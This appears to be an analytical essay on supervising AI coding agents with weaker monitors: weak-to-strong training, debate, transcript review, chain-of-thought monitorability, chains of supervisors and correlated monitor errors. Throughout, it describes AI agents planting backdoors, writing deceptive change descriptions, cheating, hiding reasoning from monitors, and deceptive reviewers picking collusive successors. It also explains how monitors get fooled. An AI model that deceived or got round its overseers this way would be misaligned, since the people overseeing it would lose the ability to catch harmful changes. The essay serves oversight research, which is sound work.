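A software company can use proof checkers only for goals it can state formally. Engineers could state formally that a change opens no network connection outside an approved list, and require the coding agent to prove it. A small, fully trusted program could then supervise even the most capable agent on that question by checking its proof. But nobody knows how to write "this change does what our customers need and hides nothing" in a formal language. If the company lets the agent write the requirement as well as the proof, a person has to read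 the requirement, because otherwise the agent chooses the standard for its own work.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

Most work comes without a proof, so supervisors have to make judgments that are sometimes wrong. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a weak model's flawed judgments are good enough to train a much stronger one. They meant this as a small-scale version of people supervising superhuman AI. The experiment has three steps:

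1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train a copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The main measure is the share of the performance gap that the large model recovers:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

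If the small model scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the copy trained on correct answers scores 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only reproduced its supervisor's labels would have a PGR of 0.

The students consistently did better than their supervisors. When a model at the level of GPT-2 (2019) supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to encourage confident predictions. Burns and colleagues explain that the strong model has already learned a good deal about the task, so the labels only have to bring out that knowledge. A model that can write complicated code, for example, presumably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked.

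None of the methods worked consistently across all tasks, though. Results were particularly poor for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. This is a problem for supervision because that task is the one in the study most like judging another system's work.

The experiment may also have been easier than the real problem. Weak models make some mistakes systematically. An old reviewer might, for example, label every backdoor that is spread over four changes as safe. A capable student could then learn to predict the reviewer's verdicts instead of learning what is safe, because that would fit the labels better. Burns and colleagues expect this kind of imitation to be a bigger risk in future models, which will probably understand in detail how people judge things. They also note that GPT-4's training data included a lot of text by people who could do the tasks well, and nobody has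 written comparable text about superhuman work.

Weak-to-strong training can produce a more competent supervisor, but even if it succeeded completely, the reviewer would be the strong student. The company could then no longer base its trust on the reviewer being too weak to deceive. A deceptive student could also match the labels throughout training and behave differently later.

### A weak judge between two strong debaters

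Another approach keeps the weak model as the judge and has strong models help it. In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, so each has a reason to point out the flaws in the other's case. The judge only has to recognise a flaw when a debater describes it, rather than find it alone.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single strong model argues for an assigned answer, randomly right or wrong, while the judge asks questions. They also compared both methods with the judge answering alone.

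Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Compared with the judge working alone, debate helped on questions about a text that only the debaters could see and quote from. Results were mixed on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had all the information and lacked only ability. Stronger debaters made the judges modestly more accurate.

The coding agent's reviewer is mostly in the harder position, since it can see the whole change but may not understand it. Ordinary code review is also more like consultancy than debate, because the agent that wrote the change describes it to the reviewer and nobody has the job of arguing against it. A second agent arguing for rejection might help somewhat, if the two agents don't share an interest in getting the change approved.

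Since then, researchers have begun to measure how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the supervisor and the system it supervises, and evaluators have used AI supervisors on real agents instead of test questions. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), for example, AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning detected many cases of cheating. It also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

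### AI readers of long transcripts

METR depended on AI readers far more heavily when it investigated the Hugging Face hack in August 2026. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and they had to get through the 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They write in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". They spent $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, although some of it went on experiments.

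One episode resembles the code-review case quite closely. An agent submitted a code change with a false, harmless-sounding description. The AI reader that wrote up the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second AI reader review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious. METR didn't see either reader lie outright and had no specific evidence that either had played down the deception on purpose. Both seem to have been honest supervisors that judged the behaviour too leniently.

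Some of the unreliability was easy to work around. For example, an AI classifier had particular trouble telling apart two kinds of cheating, so METR merged them into one category. But the material was difficult for people too. The investigators at first thought that "PHASEONE", a recurring term on the message board, meant a stage of some project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A reader with less time or ability could easily base a whole account of events on a misunderstanding like that.

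AI readers are more useful for finding bad behaviour than for showing that there was none. If a reader reports that an agent opened a password file and cites the line of the transcript, a person can check the claim in a minute, so the company should require every flag to include a quotation and its location. But if the reader reports that a transcript of several million tokens contains nothing suspicious, the only direct way to check is to read the transcript.

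Developers estimate how much a supervisor misses by testing it on cases whose answers they already know. AISI did this for a monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations, using examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The cases that people failed to find may also be harder to detect than the ones used in the test. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that measured miss rates vary greatly with how researchers construct the test cases.

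### Reasoning that models no longer write down

A weak supervisor relies heavily on the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. When an agent deletes a folder of old log files, for example, the command is the same whether the agent is doing routine cleanup or trying to remove evidence. If the agent has written "these logs show what I did earlier", even a small model can detect the problem. Without that sentence, the supervisor has to infer the purpose from the agent's other actions, which takes much more ability.

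Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other methods, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to use it might be fragile. AISI's 2026 finding that GPT-6 Astra can solve 40-minute mathematics problems without written working supports the warning, because it shows how much reasoning a model can now do without leaving a record for a monitor to read. Without that record, the monitor is less competent even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

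That result covers only mathematics, and a model that can skip the written working when asked may still write it in ordinary use. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believe Astra does reason less in visible text. In the 2025 paper, signatories including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring.

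OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki also co-authored, looks for the causes. The researchers measured how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models got better at unwritten reasoning as they got better at predicting text in their initial training, and some architecture changes also improved it. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

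If OpenAI is right, the problem will be hard to avoid, because developers ordinarily make models more useful by improving their text prediction and giving them more reinforcement learning. To keep its agents readable, a developer would have to give up some capability or find a training method without this side effect.

Reasoning that an agent does write down can also mislead an honest supervisor. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A weak supervisor is probably the most vulnerable, because it understands the explanation better than it understands the code. A company could test for this by showing the supervisor the same changes with and without the agent's reasoning. If the supervisor approves more harmful changes when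 it sees the reasoning, it would be better to withhold the reasoning or use it only to increase suspicion.

### Ten bad actions in a million

Even a supervisor that understands what it reads can overwhelm the people it reports to, because bad actions are rare. The company's 30,000 changes a day might involve a million separate actions, such as opening a file or running a command. Suppose ten of them are bad. The supervisor catches nine of the ten and has a false alarm rate of only 0.1%, so it is right about 99.9% of the harmless actions. The number of false alarms is

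999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000.

The engineers receive about 1,009 alarms, of which only nine are real. If investigating an alarm takes as long as reading a change, they can investigate 300 a day. If they pick those 300 at random, they will find 2.7 of the bad actions on average. Together, the supervisor and the engineers would therefore miss an average of 73% of the bad actions, although the supervisor alone misses only 10%.

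A less sensitive supervisor could do better here. Suppose the company raises the threshold for an alarm so that the supervisor catches only six of the ten bad actions, but the false alarm rate falls to 0.029%. That gives 290 false alarms and six real ones. The engineers can read them all, so they find about six bad actions a day instead of 2.7. Choosing a supervisor by its miss rate alone is a mistake because it ignores how much time people have to read the alarms.

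The company could also put a slower and more careful AI reader between the supervisor and the engineers. If this second reader dismissed 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones, about 100 false alarms and eight real ones would remain. Since it reads only a thousandth of the traffic, it can spend far more effort on each case. Anthropic similarly uses one Claude model to filter another's flags. But the calculation assumes that the second reader is honest and understands the cases well enough to sort them, so the company would still partly rely on the kind of capable supervisor it was trying to do without.

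The rarity of bad actions also makes the supervisor harder to evaluate. The company can estimate the false alarm rate within a day, because nearly every action the supervisor reviews is harmless. Collecting even a few hundred real bad actions would take months, and the collection would leave out most of the ones the supervisor missed. In practice, the company has to estimate the miss rate from planted cases, and it is uncertain how closely those resemble real bad actions.

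### Judging research proposals

In some kinds of work, it is hard to say what a correct verdict would be. An experienced engineer might reject a change because the design will cause trouble in two years, and no test or proof would confirm that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies one such task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. If AI systems are going to do this research, something has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

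Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only judgments the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart, which leaves 92 pairs. Each model reads both proposals in a pair and estimates how likely it is that the researchers preferred each one.

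The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would agree 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

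Fable 5 had trouble judging Opus 4.6's proposals in this case, even though it is the newer and more capable model. Lean's kernel, which has no general ability, easily checked a proof that had eluded mathematicians for more than 160 years. So the ability gap seems to matter less than whether the work comes with something that can show whether it is right. A company that replaces a weak reviewer with a frontier model may get much better answers about bugs but hardly any better ones about whether a design is wise.

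One reason not to read too much into the 60% is that the labels record what experts preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to find out which were better. Agreement among the researchers was also only 53% before the discussions, by the same kind of estimate, and 68% for strongly held opinions afterwards. It reached 77% only when the benchmark left out the close calls. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. Further training might correct this specific fault, and the team thinks future models could close the gap with human researchers.

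But training or testing a supervisor for this kind of judgment requires labels that people have reason to believe, and these take a lot of time to produce. Some of the disagreement in TASTE came from researchers who had misread a proposal and found out only by talking to a colleague. If a company's engineers have time to read 300 changes a day, they could get through at most 75 if four of them had to read and discuss each one.

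## Chains of supervisors, each checking one slightly stronger

A chain of supervisors is meant to replace an outdated reviewer with a more capable one that the company can still trust. The company has its trusted reviewer vet a slightly stronger one, which then vets the next, and so on until the company has a trusted reviewer capable enough to review the agents.

AI systems already do some of the work that such a chain would need. Frontier models now contribute to developing their successors, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using an audit that covered ten known kinds of failure. But a chain requires each supervisor to establish that the next model isn't hiding an unknown failure, which is harder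 than correcting known ones.

### Armstrong's chain

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the 2012 paper on oracles, worked out an early version of the idea in a 2007 manuscript. In *Chaining God*, a summary for a mailing list, Armstrong (2008) admits that limited humans guiding a supremely intelligent AI "seems ridiculous". People couldn't understand such an AI well enough to trust it, but they might understand one slightly more intelligent than themselves. That AI could check the next one, and so on up to the most intelligent. In a seminar abstract, he described this as reducing the problem of making AI friendly to "the somewhat easier problem of trust".

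Each AI in the chain has to guarantee that the next one is trustworthy and keep people informed. LessWrong's *AGI Chaining* describes a version in which each AI stays at its own level after producing a successor, so that it can still communicate with those below it. The AI at the top may act only with consent from the bottom of the chain.

Armstrong also planned for failures, according to the Alignment Forum's *AGI Chaining*. If any AI in the chain calls itself or another AI untrustworthy, the chain collects diagnostic information and people start again from scratch. They also start again if the AIs pass every check but behave badly. The method is slow because each AI can be only as advanced as its predecessor can understand, and each restart goes back to an AI that people can understand. If the chain breaks without anyone noticing, the plan has no remedy and "we're probably doomed".

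### Ten links at 90%

A chain is less reliable than its links. If ten links each hold with probability 0.9, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten hold is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

For a ten-link chain to hold with probability 90%, each link must hold with probability 0.9^(1/10), or about 99%. A shorter chain is less demanding, since three links that each hold with probability 90% will all hold with probability 73%. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, roughly estimates that it might take two or three such steps to get from human-level models to the superhuman ones his team was targeting.

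A company that keeps buying stronger agents, however, keeps adding links to the chain. If it passes its trust to a new reviewer every four months and each link has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that the whole chain is still intact falls below one half after about 2.2 years. At 99% per link, this takes about 23 years. These percentages are only illustrative, and the real ones are hard to determine.

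### Rating supervisors like chess players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the success of supervision depends on the gap in ability. They had models play games in which a supervisor (the "Guard") tries to stop an adversary (the "Houdini"), and gave both sides Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A supervisor with rating E_G beats an adversary with rating E_H with probability

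p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the supervisor a 50% chance. If it is 400 points behind, its chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Each model has one rating as a supervisor and another as an adversary, and both can differ from its general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play properly, rise with general ability, and level off once the model plays about as well as anyone can. Models that wrote programs to play a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

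The researchers then used four games that resemble supervision more closely. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance of success when the final adversary's general rating is 400 points above the first supervisor's and the chain has the best number of links for that game.

| Game | The supervisor's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
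| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | Supervisor | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group through discussion and votes | Supervisor | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a backdoor | Adversary | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Supervisor | 9.4% |

These odds are poor, and even the debate result is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* blog summary also reports that success falls quickly to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

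But the table's percentages come from extending fitted lines to a 400-point gap. The general ratings of the models in the study spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. The models are also from early 2025 or before, and they deceived only because their prompts told them to.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to the company's problem. The adversary alters a program so that it still passes hidden tests but gives a wrong answer on one input of the adversary's choosing. The supervisor judges the result five times and goes with the majority. Even the strongest adversaries didn't win much more than 50% of the time against the weakest supervisors. More capable adversaries won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but the working ones were no harder to detect. If this pattern continued, the adversaries' gains would level off once nearly all their backdoors worked, and the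 10% estimate would be too pessimistic. But Engels and colleagues say their backdoors were often obvious to humans, whereas real attacks can involve several files.

### Choosing the number of links

Adding links makes the gap at each one smaller but creates more places for the chain to fail. To find the best balance, suppose the final model's general rating is D points above the first supervisor's, and n links divide this gap equally. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating on either side of the game. Finally, let a be the supervisor's advantage, in points, over an adversary of equal general ability. At each link the supervisor is then D/n − a points behind, and all n links hold with probability

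P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))]^n.

This is Engels and colleagues' formula in slightly different notation. For a total gap of 800 points, it gives:

| Links | General gap at each link | Whole chain holds, a = 600 | Whole chain holds, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 400 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 200 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 80 | 61% | Below 0.01% |

With a 600-point advantage, four links are best. With more than four, the narrower gaps don't make up for the extra chances to fail. The equation for the best number of links generally has no exact solution, so Engels and colleagues tried every value from 1 to 20. When the supervisor's advantage, D, is very large, the best number approaches D × ln(10) / 400, or nearly six links per 1,000 points.

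If supervisors have no advantage over the systems they check, a single link is always best, and even that almost always fails. A chain can therefore only extend an advantage that supervisors already have. This is a good argument for giving supervisors narrow questions. A supervisor that checks formal proofs has an enormous advantage, while one that judges whether a design is wise may have none.

The calculation also assumes that once a supervisor has successfully overseen a model, that model can serve as the next trusted supervisor. The games don't test this assumption. A supervisor wins Backdoor Code by catching a model that has planted a backdoor, which gives no reason to trust that model as a supervisor.

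Little work since then has addressed this. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) notes that the 2025 results describe how success varies with the gap but include no theory of how to allocate oversight, and it proposes one. That theory could help a company decide where to focus its checking, but whether a vetted model can vet another is a separate question.

### What one bad link does to the rest

Multiplying the supervisors' success rates is correct only if they fail independently. In that case, a chain of ten supervisors that each succeed 90% of the time would succeed about 35% of the time. If a single shared blind spot caused all their failures, they would succeed or fail together, and the chain would succeed 90% of the time, but no supervisor would detect the failures that remained. Models with similar training are likely to share errors.

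A deceptive model creates a worse kind of dependence. If the second reviewer in the chain accepts a deceptive third reviewer, the third can reject honest candidates for the fourth position until it finds one that shares its aims. The same can happen at every later link. The company would receive ten favourable reports, but only the first two would come from honest reviewers, and the second of those would be wrong.

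*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related danger in using AI to do safety research. Each result may be correct, but the overall safety assessment can still be wrong if people misjudge how correlated the results' uncertainties are. A developer could then deploy a misaligned AI before anyone discovers the error.

A chain can also become misaligned gradually, without any model deceiving anyone. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models on their own outputs. In each round, the "teacher" was the current model with an extra cue in its prompt, and the "student" was the same model trained to answer like the teacher without the cue. The student then became the next teacher. The training used 20 harmful requests, all of which the models initially refused or answered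 safely.

When the cue was just the word "Excellent", one version of this training raised Phi-4 14B's compliance with harmful requests from 26% to 94% on a separate test, and Qwen3 14B's from 31% to 97%. The cue "Do not help with my request" caused no such increase. In a more realistic version, a simulated user praised Qwen3's refusals, and its compliance still rose to as much as 55%.

This was training rather than vetting, and an ordinary safety test between rounds would have revealed the change. But a test can miss a gradual decline if the company compares each model only with the one before. Suppose the company accepts any reviewer that catches at least 98% as many backdoors as its predecessor. After 20 passing replacements, the latest reviewer might catch only 67% as many as the original. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring models that improve themselves, avoids this by measuring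 drift from the initial model instead of the preceding one.

### The first model that could deceive

The main dispute is whether trust in the first reviewer can extend to the later ones. The company trusts the first reviewer because it is too weak to deceive anyone. If each reviewer is stronger than the last, one will eventually be able to deceive the company. If the ninth is the first with that ability, the earlier eight may have passed every test, but their results are very weak evidence about how the ninth will behave because none of them could have cheated successfully.

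At that link, the company can no longer argue that the reviewer couldn't deceive anyone, so it needs evidence that the reviewer wouldn't. The eighth reviewer has to supply this evidence, but whatever makes it unable to deceive may also make it bad at recognising deception. If nine of ten links are 99.9% reliable and this one is 60% reliable, the whole chain holds about 59% of the time, and improving the other nine would make almost no difference.

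Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar problem in the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about handing safety research over to AI systems. If people can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones, their approval can't train an AI to produce good ones. The post's author replied with a deliberately simple example of a chain. An AI that faithfully simulates a researcher working for three months creates one that simulates six months of work, which creates one that simulates twelve, and so on. Each AI has to handle only a small change, so the main thing it has to check is whether its successor is faking good behaviour.

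One commenter compared this to "IQ 60 people controlling IQ 80 people", who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. The author agreed that control wouldn't last, since the AIs at the end of the chain could do whatever they liked. But trust might last if each trustworthy AI made sure the next was trustworthy too.

This is an argument by induction, so it needs a trustworthy first model and a reason to think that every trustworthy model will choose a trustworthy successor. The second part can fail even when the reviewer is honest, because a deceptive successor can fool it. Yudkowsky doubted the first part as well, because he thought an AI able to simulate him successfully would already be dangerous. The author replied that researchers could study this danger and work to avoid it, but agreed that preventing the early AIs from faking good behaviour was most of the problem left for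 people to solve.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points to mathematical work from 2013 onwards on how an agent could justify trusting a successor that it can't fully simulate. A consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that demands proof before it trusts anything has trouble approving even a successor that reasons from the same axioms. Language models don't work this way, so the result doesn't rule out a chain of reviewers, but it shows that passing on trust can be difficult even between honest, idealised agents.

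### Small steps

Defenders of chains can reply that if the steps are small, the first reviewer able to deceive will barely be able to. Its deception should be clumsy, and the reviewer checking it will be nearly as capable. This is a reasonable answer if abilities grow gradually, but they sometimes jump suddenly, as GPT-6 Astra's unwritten reasoning did. A company that buys its models can't ask for models of intermediate ability to fill the gap.

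Small errors also need not add up if each generation corrects them. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* calls this hope a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs that start out aligned, wise and competent enough make their successors more so. The essay argues with fair confidence that something like this basin exists, but leaves open how it works and how hard it is to reach. It gives AIs that start well a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as a month.

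That estimate concerns a whole handover of AI safety work, and the essay mostly assumes that the first AIs aren't scheming against people. It therefore addresses gradual drift much better than the risk from the first AI capable of deception. For that risk, the essay recommends handing over to AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires, partly because less capable AIs are less likely to be schemers.

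### Fresh evidence at each link

The company can repeat the tests for deceptive ability at each link, plant new backdoors and inspect the model's internal activity, so it doesn't have to rely on the previous reviewer's word. Leike argues that each additional kind of consistency check raises the ability a model needs to keep lying successfully. But he warns that a superhuman model should recognise when people start trusting it on questions they can't check, which makes this a natural moment for it to turn on them.

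If a check finds deception and the company trains the reviewer until the warning disappears, the reviewer may only learn to hide its deception better. In the LessWrong discussion, some commenters preferred to discard the reviewer and train a new one by a different method, using the check only to accept or reject the result.

How well this works depends on how common deceptive models are. Suppose a check catches 90% of deceptive reviewers and never rejects an honest one. If half of all training attempts produce a deceptive reviewer, the one the company accepts has about a 9% chance of being deceptive. If 99% of attempts do, the chance is 91%. Rejecting bad candidates therefore works well when honest reviewers are reasonably common, but poorly when almost every training attempt produces a deceptive one. Nobody knows which case will apply to the first models able to deceive their supervisors.

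### Keeping the earlier models in use

Armstrong requires consent from the bottom of the chain, so a deceptive model near the top can't simply replace everyone who might object. An unaltered copy of the first reviewer also can't pick up new flaws from later reviewers. One LessWrong commenter suggested quarantining the first model caught reasoning deceptively and letting only earlier models study it.

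A chain of supervisors works only if the earlier reviewers stay unchanged. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that revising an evaluator with outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots. This might happen if a company updates its old reviewer using changes that the reviewer approved last year.

An old reviewer still can't judge work that it doesn't understand. If it has to approve every change, it will either block many good ones or rely on the newer reviewer's explanations, which gives no protection if the newer reviewer is lying. It is more useful for questions it can answer alone, such as whether a change opens a network connection, and for repeating the original tests on each new reviewer. The engineers would have to review its objections as part of the 300 changes they can read each day.

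## Splitting supervision among several models, and the errors they share

If an old model checks only for new network connections, other supervisors have to check everything else. The company could add a small classifier that looks for edits to the tests, a program that compares each change with the request behind it, and a frontier model that investigates anything odd. No single supervisor would then have to be both trustworthy and highly capable, but the arrangement only works if the supervisors fail on different changes.

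### Three ways to divide the work

The company can divide supervision by task, so that each supervisor answers one question about every change. It can also divide supervision by evidence, so that one supervisor reads the code, for example, while another sees only a log of what the code did in an isolated test run. If an agent hides a backdoor behind reassuring comments, the comments could mislead the first supervisor, but the second never sees them.

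The third way to divide supervision is by how much damage each supervisor could do if it went wrong. The power to dismiss an alarm, for example, is much more dangerous than the power to raise one, because a wrongly dismissed alarm can let a backdoor through, while a false alarm takes up ten minutes of an engineer's time. So the company might let its frontier model add objections but not overrule the old reviewer's. It can make this rule without knowing whether the frontier model is honest.

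Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* similarly divides whole projects into four roles. It describes the roles in general terms, and the table applies them to the code-review case.

| Role | Who does it | In the code-review case | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing plans | AI models that compete to write proposals and critiques | Several models draft ways to replace the payments library | People see a bad plan, which they can reject |
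| Choosing plans | People, with advice from competing AI systems | Engineers pick a draft after reading the objections | The company carries out a bad plan |
| Executing plans | Specialised agents with small, incremental tasks | Coding agents write the changes one at a time | A harmful change reaches the supervisors |
| Overseeing plans | Specialised AI systems that report to people | Supervisors check each change against the plan | Harm goes unnoticed |

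People can't choose among 30,000 changes a day, so they could choose among plans instead. If the average plan covers 200 changes, a day's work comes from 150 plans. The engineers could read all of them and still have 150 readings left for alarms. People also seem to take plans more seriously than single actions, as Claude Code's users do. But a backdoor can fit within an approved plan, so somebody still has to examine the code.

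### Whether one part ends up as dangerous as the whole

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that dividing an AI into services helps. In an imaginary exchange with Drexler, he predicts that either the parts will fail to capture "the heart of intelligence" and be too limited to matter, or one part will contain enough general intelligence to pose the entire alignment problem on its own. He adds that he may be misrepresenting the real Drexler.

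Drexler thinks the scheme would work even with superintelligent components, and he doesn't propose to keep them unintelligent. In his view, safety comes from the relationships between the components, because diverse critics with different information and competing objectives would expose a bad plan.

For supervision, the first half of Soares's dilemma seems fairly weak. Lean's kernel captures nothing of the heart of intelligence, yet it could still check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The second half is harder to answer. A monitor that can work out that four innocent-looking changes add up to a backdoor could probably design one too, even if it is assigned only a narrow task. But if supervision is split among several models, the backdoor gets through only if the others also miss it or help the monitor hide it.

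### Three supervisors that each miss 10%

Suppose the company has three supervisors, each with a miss rate of 10%, and any of them can block a change. If they fail independently, the share of bad changes that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of bad changes fool all three, perhaps because none of them understands a certain kind of encryption. Each supervisor still misses 10% overall, so it also misses 5% of bad changes for reasons of its own. If those other misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

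0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%.

The shared blind spot makes a backdoor 50 times more likely to get through, although no supervisor has become less accurate. A fourth supervisor with the same blind spot would hardly help. An agent that keeps submitting different backdoors would need 1,000 attempts on average to get one through if the supervisors' errors were independent, but only 20 if they share the blind spot. It would also be easier to explain away 19 blocked backdoors than 999, which someone would probably notice.

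The company also has to decide how many objections should block a change. The table assumes that each supervisor has a false alarm rate of 0.5% and that false alarms are independent.

| Rule | Misses if independent | Misses if 5% fool all three | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor alone | 10% | 10% | 150 |
| Any of three can block | 0.1% | 5.0% | About 450 |
| Two of three must object | 2.8% | 5.8% | About 2 |

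If the supervisors are independent, requiring two objections is a costly mistake, because it raises the miss rate from 0.1% to 2.8%. If they share the blind spot, it raises the rate only from 5.0% to 5.8% and gets rid of nearly all the false alarms. The best rule therefore depends on how correlated the errors are, which the company can't learn by testing each supervisor separately. (If the supervisors also share their false alarms, letting any of them block becomes cheaper, since they will all flag the same harmless changes.)

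### Programs that failed together

Engineers relied on this kind of independence long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. The Airbus A310, for example, used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. The reliability calculations assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

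Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of this assumption. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers then ran every version on a million random test cases.

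Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This works in exact mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Programs from different universities also shared the faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed, so having different teachers and classmates hadn't prevented them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

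One possible explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. Another is that compilers and tests catch careless slips, which tend to be unique, and leave behind the misconceptions that people share. The second explanation is worrying for supervisors, because if the company tests them on planted backdoors and fixes whatever they miss, the remaining blind spots will tend to be the ones its testers share.

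The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may add less reliability than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Some supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accused critics of describing the work inaccurately.

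Independence is also hard to show when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in extremely reliable software. The company needs less reliability than an aircraft does, but it would still have to plant about 3,000 backdoors and see none get past all three supervisors to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% would.

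### Different developers, similar mistakes

Models often make the same mistakes, which may limit the variety gained by buying supervisors from several developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers.

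Changing developers helped surprisingly little. On that set, having the same developer was associated with only about 2 percentage points more agreement. More accurate models had noticeably more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Developer names can also mislead a buyer. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

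A supervisor that only approves or blocks has just one way to be wrong about a bad change, so what matters more is how often several models are wrong about the same case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. To find out how many independent judges the panel was worth, Kohli used the formula

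n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases. It came to 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the sentences, almost exactly the size of the shared blind spot in the example above. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened on fewer than one sentence in 1,000. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped.

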